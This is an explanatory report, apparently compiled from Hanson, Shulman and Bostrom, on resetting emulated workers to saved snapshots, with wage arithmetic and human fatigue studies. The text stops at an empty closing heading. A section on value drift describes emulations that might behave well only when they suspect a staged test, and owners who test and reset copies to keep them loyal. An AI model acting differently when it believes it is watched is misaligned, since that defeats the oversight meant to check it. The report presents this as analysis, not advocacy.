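# Resetting emulated workers to a saved copy instead of resting or repairing them

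## Brain emulations, saved copies and what it costs to run one

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but a few writers have worked out what an economy full of them might look like. Because an emulation is software, its operator could reset it once it grew tired or distressed, by deleting it and starting again from a copy saved when it was rested and alert. The alternative is maintenance, which means keeping the same worker fit through rest, repair, treatment or care. The two main accounts of such an economy are the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which calls emulations "ems", and Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Both describe economies in which short-lived copies do most of the work.

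### What an emulation would be

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that behaves like the original brain because the same internal causes are at work in it. A model that only gets the outputs right is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist would have the memory or would report that it had none.

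To build a brain emulation, researchers would have to record living neurons as they fire, because a wiring diagram alone does not show how each cell responds to its inputs. They would also have to map the wiring by fixing a dead brain chemically, cutting it into sections some tens of nanometres thick, imaging every section under an electron microscope and tracing which neuron connects to which. This mapping destroys the brain, so the first people to be emulated would not be alive when their emulations ran. Modellers would then write equations for each neuron and each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, and tune them until the model's activity matched the recordings. They would also connect the model to a real or simulated body that supplies it with sensations and carries out its movements.

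None of this is close for humans. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. The newest fly map, which Google published in 2026, covers 166,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a person, according to Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026). The largest piece of human brain imaged in such detail measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully checked neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells. Computing is further along than brain mapping. Lu and colleagues have run 86 billion model neurons on a cluster of about 14,000 graphics processors, at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But they inferred the connections from brain scans far too coarse to show synapses, so their network matched a human brain in size but did not copy any particular person's.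 Maximilian Schons, one of the report's lead authors, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human brain will likely run on a computer within the next few decades.

The amount of computing a faithful emulation needs is very uncertain. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second. Today's largest supercomputers exceed the low end of that range by a factor of more than a thousand and fall short of the high end by a factor of several hundred billion. The requirement depends on how much biology the model must include. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate costs for two cases, and even the more detailed one omits the long-term changes in synapses that underlie learning. An emulation of that kind could not form new memories, which would make it a poor worker.

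Their estimates also leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that helps to regulate sleep and much else. This is relevant to why software would get tired at all. The usual answer is that fatigue is copied along with everything else in the brain. Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when the first emulations arrive, so engineers will be able to apply a limited set of tweaks but not usefully redesign the emulations. In that case, a program faithful enough to do a person's job will probably also tire the way the person does. If somebody instead finds a tweak that removes the need for sleep, a good part of the case for resets will disappear.

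### Saving, copying and restarting

Suppose somebody scans a tax accountant called Ruth and gets her emulation to run. At any instant, the running program consists of some code and an extremely long list of numbers, which record the voltage of each model neuron, the strength of each synapse, the levels of whatever chemicals the model tracks, and the state of the simulated body. If an operator stops the program and saves these numbers, they can be loaded into another suitable machine next week or in fifty years, and the program will carry on from the next instant, with Ruth halfway through the same thought. Computer operators save and restart ordinary programs like this all the time. A working emulation is a very large assumption, but if one existed, saving and restarting it would be the least speculative part of resetting emulated workers.

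The rest of this report distinguishes four terms. The emulation is Ruth as software, in general. A snapshot is the stored record of her complete mental state at one moment, such as nine o'clock on Monday morning after a good night's sleep. An instance is one running copy, from the moment somebody starts it until somebody deletes, stores or retires it. The template is the emulation whose snapshot the operator uses to start many workers, in this case the Ruth who slept well on Sunday night. If the operator starts two hundred instances from Monday's snapshot, two hundred workers will remember Ruth's childhood, know the tax rules as well as she does and believe that it is just after nine on Monday. The template can take the day off, or study a change in the law so that next month's snapshot includes what she learned.

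Hanson says a new copy starts with exactly the same memories and mental habits as the original, then diverges as it has new experiences. Suppose one instance of Ruth prepares a dentist's tax return while another prepares the return of a man who is hiding a yacht. By noon the second has learnt something about yachts and is in a worse mood, and only her synapses hold those changes. Two instances would stay the same only if they ran on exactly the same inputs with no randomness, and then there would be no point in paying for both. There is also no obvious way to merge their memories afterwards, since that would take an understanding of brains that Hanson assumes nobody has. When the second Ruth is ended, whatever she learnt about yachts and didn't write down is lost.

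### What an hour costs

Emulations need not run at human speed. On faster hardware, Ruth would think faster, and the outside world would seem to her to slow down. "An hour" is then ambiguous, so it helps to count in subjective hours, the hours the emulation experiences. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with a digital-economy group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hanson guesses that emulations would typically run at a thousand times human speed. At that speed, Ruth would finish a working day of eight subjective hours in about 29 seconds.

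Speed costs money. Hanson's assumption is that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, and that this probably holds across a range of at least a million times faster and a million times slower than a human. The consequence is simple and a little surprising. Let *k* be the cost of running Ruth for one clock hour at human speed. At *s* times human speed, a clock hour costs *k* × *s*. But in that clock hour she lives through *s* subjective hours, so

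cost per subjective hour = (*k* × *s*) / *s* = *k*.

The cost of a subjective hour does not depend on the emulation's speed. If an hour of Ruth costs $2 at human speed (an invented figure), then running her a thousand times faster costs $2,000 per clock hour. She does a thousand hours of accountancy in that time, so each hour of work still costs $2. Her running cost is this price for one subjective hour of one instance, covering hardware, energy and cooling. Hanson expects energy and cooling to cost about as much as renting the hardware.

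On present machines, the assumption looks doubtful at very low and very high speeds. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains are memory and the links between chips, and no longer raw processing power. A machine has to hold all of Ruth in memory however slowly it runs her, which should make a very slow Ruth expensive per subjective hour. The time signals take to travel between chips will limit a very fast one. Hanson, though, is thinking of specialised, highly parallel hardware that does not exist yet. The assumption also matters little when comparing an hour of Ruth's work with an hour of her rest at the same speed.

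Based on the figures for the 86-billion-neuron run, each hour of simulated brain time took between 0.9 and 1.7 million processor-hours, which would be far too expensive for routine work such as preparing a tax return. The rest of this report assumes that the cost has fallen to well below what a skilled human earns.

### Why wages would fall towards running cost

Hanson and Shulman both argue that pay would not stay high for long in such a world. The following example illustrates their reasoning, again with invented prices.

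1. An instance of Ruth earns $60 for an hour of tax work and costs $2 to run. Whoever is entitled to copy her starts another one.
2. The new instances compete with the old ones for the same clients. The price of an hour's tax work drops to $40, then $20, then $10.
3. Every instance needs a machine to run on, so the demand for hardware pushes up its rent, and an hour of Ruth now costs $3.
4. Copying continues for as long as the next instance would earn more than it costs. It stops when the two figures meet, at around $3.

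Human wages do not behave this way at present, mainly because it takes more than twenty years to produce an accountant, while starting another instance takes only as long as loading a file. Growing demand for accountancy would not keep Ruth's pay up either, because any rise above running cost would be a reason to start more copies of her. Shulman concludes that in a perfectly competitive market, emulations would earn just enough for their own subsistence, which includes rented hardware and bandwidth. That could be far too little for a human to live on.

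Hanson's estimate is looser than this. Once about a thousand scanned people are competing for the jobs, and engineers have found about a thousand useful tweaks, he expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities. With hardware at $3, Ruth could earn up to about $12. The factor of four is uncertain, since it is one economist's judgement about a market that has never existed. Hanson also points out that emulations earning this little need never go hungry or fall ill.

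The argument holds only if there is real competition. If one firm held the only good accountant emulation, it could start a few thousand instances, refuse to start more and keep the price up, much as software companies do with their products. Shulman thinks a close-knit group of copies might limit its own numbers to keep its price up and pay for further research. This is why Hanson requires a thousand competing originals before he will say wages have fallen.

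It also depends on copying being largely unrestricted. A government could cap the number of instances or set a minimum wage for them. Hanson replies that only strong global coordination could enforce such limits, and that this would take a great deal of surveillance. Shulman worries that a country that restrained itself would fall behind one that did not, and might then drop its rules. Both replies are plausible, but they are political predictions and much less certain than the arithmetic above.

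Finally, the scenario assumes that nothing cheaper is already doing Ruth's job. Hanson supposed in 2016 that other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. That assumption has probably lost more plausibility since then than any of the others. If it is wrong, Ruth may never earn a wage.

### The price of an hour off

Under these assumptions, rest is expensive for employers of emulations in a way that it is not for employers of human beings. An accounting firm today pays its staff for the hours they work, and they sleep at home at no extra charge to the firm. An emulated accountant is still running when she sleeps. The machine has to update her neurons all night just as it does all day, so by the proportional rule a subjective hour of sleep costs as much as a subjective hour of tax work.

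The income from Ruth's working hours therefore has to cover the cost of her other hours. If running her costs *r* an hour and she works *h* hours out of every 24, each hour of work costs 24*r*/*h*. Hanson guesses that emulations would work perhaps 12 hours a day, which gives 2*r*. At a more humane 8 hours, it is 3*r*. With hardware at $3 an hour, that means $6 or $9 for an hour of work that sells for at most $12, and in a harsher market for not much more than $3. A competitor whose emulations could somehow work every hour they ran would pay only $3 per hour of work and could take the business. Shulman argues that when competition is this intense, even a modest advantage in productivity would let one line of emulations outbid the rest for hardware. The calculation is the same whether the bill is paid by an employer, an owner or Ruth herself, renting her own machine.

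If the operator pauses Ruth at six in the evening, she is just as tired when she restarts, however long she was in storage, because the simulated brain has to run in order to recover. Running the night at a thousand times human speed finishes it in half a minute but doesn't lower the cost, since the number of subjective hours is the same. The payer can instead pay for one good night's sleep, save a copy of Ruth when she wakes up, and start every working day from that copy.

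## The proposal to copy a rested worker and delete it after the task

Starting each day from a saved morning copy is only one way an owner could deal with a tired emulation. The owner is whoever controls the machine and the snapshots, possibly Ruth herself. Suppose it is six in the evening and one instance of Ruth has spent nine subjective hours on tax returns. The owner has six options, which are easy to confuse.

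| Option | What the owner does | Ruth's tiredness | Ruth's memory of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops the program and stores its state | Unchanged when she restarts | Stays |
| Rest | Keeps her running, asleep or idle | Fades over some subjective hours | Stays |
| Repair | Edits her state, or pays for treatment while she runs | Depends on the edit or treatment | Mostly stays |
| Reset | Ends her and starts another instance from the morning's snapshot | Absent in the new instance | Absent in the new instance |
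| Retire | Takes her off work for good but keeps her running, usually very slowly | Fades, at whatever speed she runs | Stays |
| Delete | Ends her, erases her state and puts nobody in her place | Ends with her | Gone |

A pause leaves Ruth as tired as she was, because a brain recovers only while it runs. To run her, the machine applies the same rule over and over:

next state = *f*(current state, input)

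Ruth's tiredness is somewhere in the emulation's current state, in the levels of the simulated chemicals or the strengths of the synapses, so pausing her only preserves it. That leaves the owner three ways to get a rested Ruth: keep running the emulation while she sleeps (rest), change some of the numbers in the state directly (repair), or replace the whole state with an older one (reset).

Repair is the difficult option if nobody understands brains well. Shulman imagines software changes that mimic drugs or neurosurgery, and expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, though they would occasionally make it more productive. Repair can also mean an ordinary course of therapy, but Ruth has to run during it, and somebody pays for those hours.

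Nick Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that ending an emulation can involve two separate events, stopping the program and erasing the stored information. A human death normally involves both. An owner who resets Ruth could stop the six o'clock instance but keep her final state on file. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, so the price of storage probably wouldn't prevent this. Bostrom suggests that a temporary stop may matter no more than a night's sleep, while a permanent one may be equivalent to a permanent coma. Whether ending the tired Ruth kills her is a harder question, and the owner can reset her without answering it.

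### Shulman's procedure

Shulman starts by noting that people work much better at some times than at others. Fatigue, distractions and boredom reduce how much they get done, and they do no work while asleep. An employer of humans has to accept these less productive hours, but an employer of emulations could instead copy a rested worker for a task and delete the copy afterward.

1. Save the worker's state regularly.
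2. Find the snapshot from the moment when she was most productive.
3. When a short task comes in, start a copy from that snapshot and give it the task.
4. Delete the copy as soon as it finishes, and use the machine to run a fresh copy for the next task.

Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

Many tasks need more preparation than that. Suppose a client sends 400 pages of records, which take Ruth two hours to read. If every copy had to read them first, none would still be at its best when it started on the return. Shulman's solution is to have one instance read the records and then save a new snapshot of her. Twenty copies start from that snapshot, each preparing a different part of the return. All twenty remember reading the records, but the owner has paid for only one reading.

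The new snapshot also includes two hours of tiredness, which probably matters little. After a ten-hour briefing, the tiredness would matter a lot, since every copy would start the job exhausted. The obvious fix is to let the instance who did the reading sleep before saving her, so that one night's sleep can serve any number of copies.

Bostrom describes the same division of labour on a larger scale. Some emulations would run continuously for years on a special learning track, with rest, sleep, coaches and performance reviews. The best of them would become templates for millions of fresh copies a day. He expects employers to put great effort into training, since a small improvement in a template would benefit every copy. Shulman describes a harsher form of training, in which an experimenter could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them all, build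 the next template from those that did best and delete the rest.

The drawback for the owner is that a reset erases everything the worker learnt that day, which Bostrom describes as retrograde amnesia. A novelist who forgot the previous chapter each morning would make little progress, but Bostrom suggests that a trained shop assistant may need to remember new information for only twenty minutes. Ruth's work falls in between. She can forget a simple tax return once she has prepared it, but she would need very good notes to handle a tax dispute that lasts a year.

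Bostrom thinks many emulations might live for only one subjective day, and tiredness is just one of his reasons. A business could start copies when demand rises and delete them when it falls. It could also delete a whole workforce to replace it with copies of a better template. An instance of Ruth could be rested, content and good at her job, and still be deleted because an instance of somebody else is four per cent faster.

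### Hanson's spurs

In Hanson's version, the main Ruth goes on living from day to day and makes short-lived copies of herself, which he calls spurs. She makes several when she gets up in the morning, and they do their tasks and then end or retire by the close of the working day. She sleeps and makes more the next morning. Each new batch remembers what she did the day before, but not what that day's spurs did.

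Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in such an economy, with many tasks taking about a subjective hour, and he estimates that using them would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Ending one spur and starting another on the same machine amounts to a reset. It also has the same drawback, since no remaining worker learns from a task that only the deleted spur remembered.

For some jobs, though, the forgetting is useful. Hanson's examples include counselling, auditing and law enforcement. A police spur could search somebody's private records, report any crimes and then end, and everything else it had seen would be forgotten. He also describes a "safe", a sealed computer that lets out only a single yes or no. Suppose Ruth wants to convince a banker that her client is solvent, but can't show him the file. She and the banker each put a spur into the safe. Ruth's spur shows the file to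 the banker's spur, who sends out a "yes", and then both end. The banker learns only that he would agree with Ruth if he knew what she knows. A rested worker is no better at keeping these secrets than a tired one, so there would be some demand for spurs even if emulations never got tired.

### Retirement at very slow speed

A spur who has finished her task can retire at a slow speed instead of being deleted. Hanson says this is very cheap, which follows from his assumption that cost is proportional to speed. If running Ruth at human speed costs $3 an hour, retiring her at a thousandth of that speed costs about $26 a year.

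In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky also suggests that what he calls temporary digital people could complete a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly and cheaply. He thinks this could make some people comfortable with copying themselves for short jobs. That seems right, since a job followed by a pleasant retirement is easier to agree to than the job alone.

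However, a subjective hour costs the same at any speed, so an hour of retirement costs $3, just like an hour of work. The $26 is low mainly because running Ruth slowly postpones most of her retirement. She lives through fewer than nine hours in that year, and her first night's sleep would take about eleven months.

*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains how Hanson estimated the slowest speed at which an owner could sensibly run an emulation. Slowing an emulation down doesn't reduce the memory it needs, so once memory is the main cost, slowing it further saves almost no money. From the prices and brain estimates available in 2015, Hanson put the limit at around a ten-billionth of human speed, give or take several orders of magnitude. Grace calculates that somebody who had run at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. At the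 same speed, a retired Ruth would experience about three seconds in a thousand years.

The cost of running the retirees would also grow. At a thousand times human speed, a worker lives about 365,000 subjective days in one clock year. If one spur retires each subjective day and then runs at a thousandth of human speed, after a year all the retirees together cost more than a third as much to run as the working instance. The owner can reduce this cost by slowing them further, but then they experience even less subjective time.

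A slow retiree therefore relies on a promise that somebody will keep the machine on for a very long time. Hanson says that instability in the wider civilisation would limit how long such retirees could expect to live, and his rough extrapolation from past eras gives the whole era of emulations only a year or two of clock time. A retiree running at a thousandth of human speed would experience nine to eighteen hours in that time. Slow retirement is clearly better for Ruth than deletion if the promise is kept, but otherwise it may add only hours to her life.

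### Who agrees to this, and why

Unless owners force workers to comply, the proposal depends on workers accepting a very short life. Shulman and Hanson give different accounts of why workers would accept it.

Shulman answers that the successful emulations would be those willing to be deleted. He calls a group of them a superorganism: related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the aims they share. Some might consider it enough that a near-identical copy survived. Others might see deletion as a real loss but accept it, as a soldier might accept death for her country, provided that other copies took up their life projects. Shulman expects that the people best suited to emulation would have some mixture of these views as well as talent for the job, and that training would strengthen their willingness. Even a selfish emulation would have a reason to go along with the training.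 If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she will want them to care about each other.

Hanson thinks the arrangement needs much less devotion than this. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that it could rely mostly on contracts and property rights. Before creating a copy, an emulation could agree to the terms of the copy's life, including what resources it starts with and that it ends when it can no longer pay to run. He notes that farmers have long lived with the risk of starving if their land didn't yield enough, without sharing one another's values. There would be some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but probably far less than a superorganism would require. In *The Age of Em*, he adds that emulations would see the end of a spur as choosing not to remember a part of themselves.

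Shulman's and Hanson's accounts differ on whether the copy will still be willing to end when the work is done. In the morning, Ruth agrees that one of her copies will end after work. By six in the evening, that copy has had a day of her own, which could have changed her mind. In Shulman's superorganism she is still willing, because her owner chose and trained her to be. Under Hanson's contract she might not be, and somebody would then have to hold her to a deal she remembers making but would no longer make. Hanson replies that emulations would need a system of property rights anyway, to protect them from theft and enslavement by others, so applying it among copies of one person would cost little extra. That may be true, but a low cost of enforcement doesn't make the copy willing.

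It is probably easy to find people who will agree in the morning to be copied and have the copy deleted after the task. In *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion thread from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter says that some people would allow copying with almost no assurances about what happens to the copy, such as an egoist who doesn't identify with copies of himself. But his copies will be egoists too, and at six o'clock they will be the ones facing deletion. He would make a very bad template, because his ready consent is almost no evidence of how his copies will behave.

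Karnofsky offers a more practical test. Before copying herself, a digital person could examine her state of mind to judge whether the copy would cooperate, since it would start in the same state. This should work well for an hour-long task but less well for a month-long one. He also imagines a copy choosing her own reset. If a New Yorker's copy moved to Chicago as an experiment and regretted it, she could replace herself with another copy of the version who had stayed.

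Bostrom doubts that it matters much whether the workers are free or enslaved. At subsistence wages neither would have anything left over, and investors would copy whoever was most compliant. He describes a typical short-lived worker waking up with memories of graduating at the top of his class, a holiday, a good night's sleep and a rousing speech with stirring music. The worker is eager to start and not very troubled that he will be deleted that evening, because employers select workers who don't mind this much.

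### Resets against value drift

Owners might also want to reset workers who aren't tired, because an instance's motives and loyalties may gradually change as she gains experience. This is called value drift. Suppose a defence ministry employs Ruth to go through its secret accounts. She sleeps well and her work is excellent, but after three months she has come to think that the public ought to know about some of what she has read. Rest doesn't help the ministry, since she keeps her memories when she sleeps. Repair would require somebody to know which of her synapses hold her loyalty to the ministry. A reset returns her to the state she was in before she opened the accounts.

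In Shulman's method for producing trustworthy workers, the owner starts many copies from a single snapshot and puts them through psychological tests and staged situations while observing their software directly. This gives a clear picture of the snapshot's loyalties, which every later copy will share when it starts. The copies then agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values can diverge.

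Bostrom explains why the time each copy runs has to be limited. Tests can make an owner very confident about how an emulation behaves when started from a particular prepared state, but they show less about the emulation the further it develops from that state. Even if Ruth never tired, the tests would still apply only to her first few hours, so a cautious owner would keep resetting her, perhaps just as often.

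Bostrom points out that a clever emulation might guess that she is in a simulated test and behave well for that reason, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to situations where she is more confident that the events are real. Hanson sees this suspicion as an advantage. Emulations would agree to occasional simulations that they couldn't tell from reality, so anyone in an unusual situation would suspect a test and be especially loyal. Both can be right, since the suspicion will keep Ruth honest as long as she thinks an opportunity to betray the ministry might be fake, but not when the opportunity is obviously too elaborate to have been staged.

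Shulman applies this method to government and arms control as well as office work. A government could staff its army, civil service and police with copies of one tested snapshot and replace each copy after a short period of work. He thinks it could use them to uphold a liberal democratic constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state. Resets could also help two countries that distrust each other to enforce an arms treaty. Each would let in joint teams of inspectors, who would be regularly reset to an earlier saved state. The inspectors could report violations but would not remember what they had learnt about the country's defences, so neither side need fear that the other would use the inspections to plan an attack.

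Resetting workers to a snapshot undoes drift but keeps any flaw the snapshot already had. If the tests miss a grudge, every copy starts each day with that same grudge, whereas ten thousand different people would be unlikely to all share it.

### Hanson's objections to superorganisms

Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, so he does not object to the copies themselves. In his post on Shulman's paper, he objects to the idea that emulations would gain so much from sharing one set of values that they would form enormous self-sacrificing groups.

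Part of his objection is that innovation suffers badly if one central emulation only ever makes brief copies of itself. Workers normally adapt to the tasks they do, and the adaptations of many copies may be hard to merge. The emulation who is best on average across all the tasks may be much worse at each one than a specialist. I think Shulman's fresh snapshots reduce this problem but don't remove it.

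He also doubts that it is easy to keep values the same across a large system. Hanson reads Shulman as treating a mind's values as a small file that an owner could copy into every part of the system. But values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, so that parts which adapt to different conditions also develop different values. Finding and correcting those differences could take a lot of work, and even workers with identical values can coordinate badly. Hanson notes that in nature and in human organisations, loyalty is strong within small groups such as teams and much weaker across a nation. Human minds have already evolved over a long time to suit loyal teams, so he expects that making them more loyal would weaken something else, perhaps mental agility.

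Hanson concedes part of Shulman's case. Where it is worth training one emulation intensely and copying it for a whole range of tasks, those copies will find it somewhat easier to agree on values and work together. But he sees no reason for this to spread to a whole civilisation.

The objection about learning is strong for work that changes from month to month, but weak for work like that of Bostrom's shop assistant. An owner could partly meet it by keeping several templates, such as one Ruth trained to work for dentists and another for shipping companies. But each would have to run for months or years to become a specialist, and her values could drift as her skills changed. The owner would have to test every template separately, and could no longer assume that the two Ruths were loyal to the same things.

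## How much work is lost to fatigue and sleep

Shulman thinks that always working with fresh copies might multiply output severalfold on tasks of less than about an hour. Hanson puts the saving from spurs at a factor of two or three in cost. An owner who used fresh copies would no longer pay for the hours in which a worker sleeps, relaxes or takes breaks, and would get a fresh worker's output in every hour that was left. The total gain multiplies the two effects:

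gain = (hours run / hours worked) × (output in a fresh hour / output in an average working hour)

Nobody can measure how much work an emulation would lose to fatigue and sleep, but researchers have about a century of data on human workers. Most of the data comes from people doing repetitive jobs, and all of it from people with biological bodies, so it may not apply fully to emulations.

### Hours not worked

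If Ruth runs around the clock, she runs for 2 hours per hour worked on a 12-hour workday and 3 on an 8-hour workday. For a five-day week of 40 hours, the ratio rises to 168/40, or 4.2. Skipping rest alone therefore reduces the running time needed for each hour of work by a factor of two or three, even if Ruth works as well at midnight as at nine in the morning.

These figures assume that the owner has to keep Ruth running through all of her free time. She does have to be run while she sleeps, but she has no commute or laundry, and her owner could pause her on Friday evening and restart her on Monday morning. If she could work for all sixteen of her waking hours, the gain from skipping rest would be only a factor of 1.5. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on how much waking time off a worker needs to keep working well.

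People also don't work for all of their working hours. Michael Burda, Katie Genadek and Daniel Hamermesh found that Americans who admit to idling at work do so for just over 50 minutes a day (Fortune, 2016). That is about a tenth of an eight-hour day, but not all of it is wasted, because short breaks seem to make up for the time they take. *The impact of supplementary short rest breaks on task performance* (Wendsche, Lohmann-Haislah and Wegge, 2016) pooled results from 705 participants whose schedules included extra breaks. The breaks reduced working time by 9.3 per cent, yet the participants got slightly more done (by 0.12 standard deviations) and did it slightly better (by 0.23). A likely reason is that people recover fastest at the very start of a break (Henning, 1989). Fresh copies wouldn't need the breaks, but skipping them would probably save their owner no more than about a tenth of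 the working day.

### The three studies Shulman cites

Shulman cites three studies of humans to show that productivity varies dramatically. In the first, from 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues had 48 healthy adults either spend four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks or go three nights without sleep. Attention and memory got steadily worse in the four-hour and six-hour groups. soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* explains that by the end, the six-hour group did as badly on a test of vigilance as people who had missed a whole night's sleep, and the four-hour group as badly as people who had missed two. The volunteers rated themselves only a little sleepier as the fortnight went on, so Ruth's owner couldn't rely on asking her how tired she was.

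The experiment is good evidence that losing sleep makes people worse at their work, but Ruth's owner has no need to deprive her of sleep. For a well-rested worker, the experiment suggests only a small gain from resetting her at six in the evening to her state at nine in the morning. Lapses of attention (slow reactions, usually anything over half a second) rose roughly in proportion to the time people had spent awake beyond 15.8 hours a day, and hardly built up before that point. The well-rested control group in *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules* also performed about equally well through 16 hours awake.

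In the second study Shulman cites, *Frequent short rest breaks from computer work*, Henning, Jacques and colleagues (1997) prompted 92 computer operators at two sites to take four short breaks an hour, totaling four and a half minutes. The 73 operators at the larger site got no more done. The 19 at the smaller site did, but only when they stretched during the breaks. The study did not assign operators to groups at random, and they skipped about half the breaks. The results are weak evidence for any effect of breaks, and they do not show that a fresh hour is several times as productive as an average one.

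The third study found much larger effects, but in people working unusually long hours. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* (Barger, Ayas and colleagues, 2006) draws on 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 American doctors in their first year of hospital training. The doctors reported at least one serious error caused by fatigue in 3.8 per cent of the months in which they worked no shifts of 24 hours or more, and in 16 per cent of the months in which they worked five or more such shifts.

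The doctors themselves decided which errors to blame on fatigue, and the errors they blamed on something else rose much less. They also worked longer in the bad months, about 79 hours a week compared with 56, which gave them more time to make mistakes. Barger and colleagues cite an earlier, more convincing randomised trial, in which serious errors were 36 per cent more frequent on a schedule with extended shifts than on one with shifts under 16 hours. But the long shifts in the survey averaged 32 hours, and an owner with a rested copy of Ruth on file would have no reason to keep her working that long.

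Errors may still matter more than speed in some jobs. *Doctors' Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* cites a 2011 review in which the risk of an accident was twice as high after about 12 hours of work as after 8. Suppose Ruth makes one serious mistake per thousand hours when fresh and two when tired. If each mistake costs as much as a hundred hours of her work, tiredness adds a tenth of an hour to the cost of every hour. If each mistake costs as much as a thousand hours, tiredness adds a full hour, and the total cost of an hour's work, including mistakes, rises from two hours' worth to three. An owner who used emulations to check reactor designs might therefore want fresh copies even if tired ones worked just as fast.

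### Output in factories and call centres

Better evidence on ordinary tiredness comes from British munitions factories in the First World War, where investigators recorded workers' weekly hours and output. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, reanalysed 122 of these weekly records, covering four groups of workers and weeks of 24 to 72.5 hours. Output rose in proportion to hours worked up to about 49 hours. After that, each extra hour added less, and hours beyond about 63 added nothing. On his fitted curve, the last 14 of those 63 hours produced only as much as about seven of the first 49, so the most these workers could produce in a week was the equivalent of about 56 ordinary hours.

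Days off mattered too. For the same number of hours, a week without a free Sunday produced about ten per cent less. Pencavel estimates that 48 hours spread over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours spread over seven. Pencavel's later paper, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), argues that a long week also reduces the following week's output if workers don't have enough time to recover.

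Suppose Ruth tires over a week in the same way. Her owner runs her for 168 hours and gets at most 56 ordinary hours of work. Fresh copies on the same machine would do 168, so the gain is threefold. If Ruth needed sleep but no other time off, her owner could run her for 63 hours of work and 56 hours of sleep, and pause her for the rest of the week. The owner would then pay for 119 hours of running to get the same 56 hours' worth of work, and the gain would fall to about 2.1 times.

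Pencavel also analysed output within the day, using 77 hourly records from women who cut shell forgings on shifts with ten and a half hours of actual work. They sped up for the first four and a half hours and then slowed down. On one of his fitted curves, output in the tenth hour was about 20 per cent below the peak, but the average hour was about 7 per cent below it, so keeping the women at their peak all day would have gained about 7 per cent. The first hour on that curve was no better than the average one because they were still warming up, so resetting them every hour to their state on arrival would have gained nothing. Another curve fits the data about equally well and puts the first hour somewhat higher. On either curve, the best time to save a worker may be some hours into the morning.

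Call-centre work is closer to office work. Collewet and Sauermann (2017), in *Working Hours and Productivity*, followed 332 agents at a Dutch call centre for about a year and a half and compared each agent's longer and shorter days. The centre set schedules by expected demand, with little regard to what the agents wanted, so it is less likely that they worked longer on days when they felt good. When hours rose by 1 per cent, calls answered rose by 0.9 per cent. At that rate, doubling a shift reduces calls answered per hour by about 7 per cent. If the same relationship held from a one-hour shift to an eight-hour one, the fall would be 19 per cent, and hourly resets would increase output by about 23 per cent. That is a large extrapolation, though, since most of the agents worked part-time.

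Two other findings from the call centre suggest a smaller gain from resetting. Call quality rose moderately on longer days, which partly made up for the lower number of calls. The slowdown was also steeper among new agents, and an owner would presumably copy an experienced one.

soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* points out that neither Pencavel nor Collewet and Sauermann could assign hours at random. The munitions records also leave out people who were off sick, so they probably understate the damage from very long weeks. But for the hours most people work, both sources put the loss from tiredness far below what a severalfold gain would require.

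### Which kinds of tiredness software would copy

Some of the tiredness in these studies came from muscles and joints. The women cutting shells handled forgings that weighed up to 140 pounds, and their hourly output rose by about 18 per cent after the factory installed machines that needed less effort. The computer operators who stretched had more comfortable eyes, legs and feet. Ruth does no heavy lifting, and the designers of her simulated body could leave out sore feet. An emulated accountant might therefore lose less work to fatigue in a 63-hour week than a munitions worker did, so resetting her would save less.

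Ruth would still get sleepy. While a person is awake, a chemical called adenosine builds up in the brain and makes them drowsy, and caffeine works mainly by blocking it. A sufficiently detailed emulation would store Ruth's adenosine level, and an engineer could try holding it at its morning value. If that worked, she could work around the clock without a reset, and resetting her in place of rest would no longer gain anything. But caffeine doesn't replace sleep in humans, and there is no strong reason to expect that holding adenosine steady would replace it in an emulation. It might only hide the effects of a long day.

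Owners could also pick people who cope well with sleep loss. *Differential Vulnerability to Sleep Loss* (Van Dongen, 2004) describes an experiment in which researchers kept eight people awake on two separate occasions. The drop in each person's vigour the first time predicted the drop the second time almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95. The sample was very small, and vigour is only how energetic people say they feel. Still, if people differ this consistently, owners would choose templates who tire little, whether or not they planned to reset them.

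Unlike tiredness, boredom doesn't go away after a night's sleep. If Ruth has prepared nine hundred tax returns this year, she will probably be just as sick of them after a holiday. A copy started from a snapshot of her second week at work remembers only a few dozen. Resets might therefore help more with tedious work than we would expect from the data on tiredness, although the owner would also lose whatever Ruth learnt from the other returns.

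### What sleep does for memory

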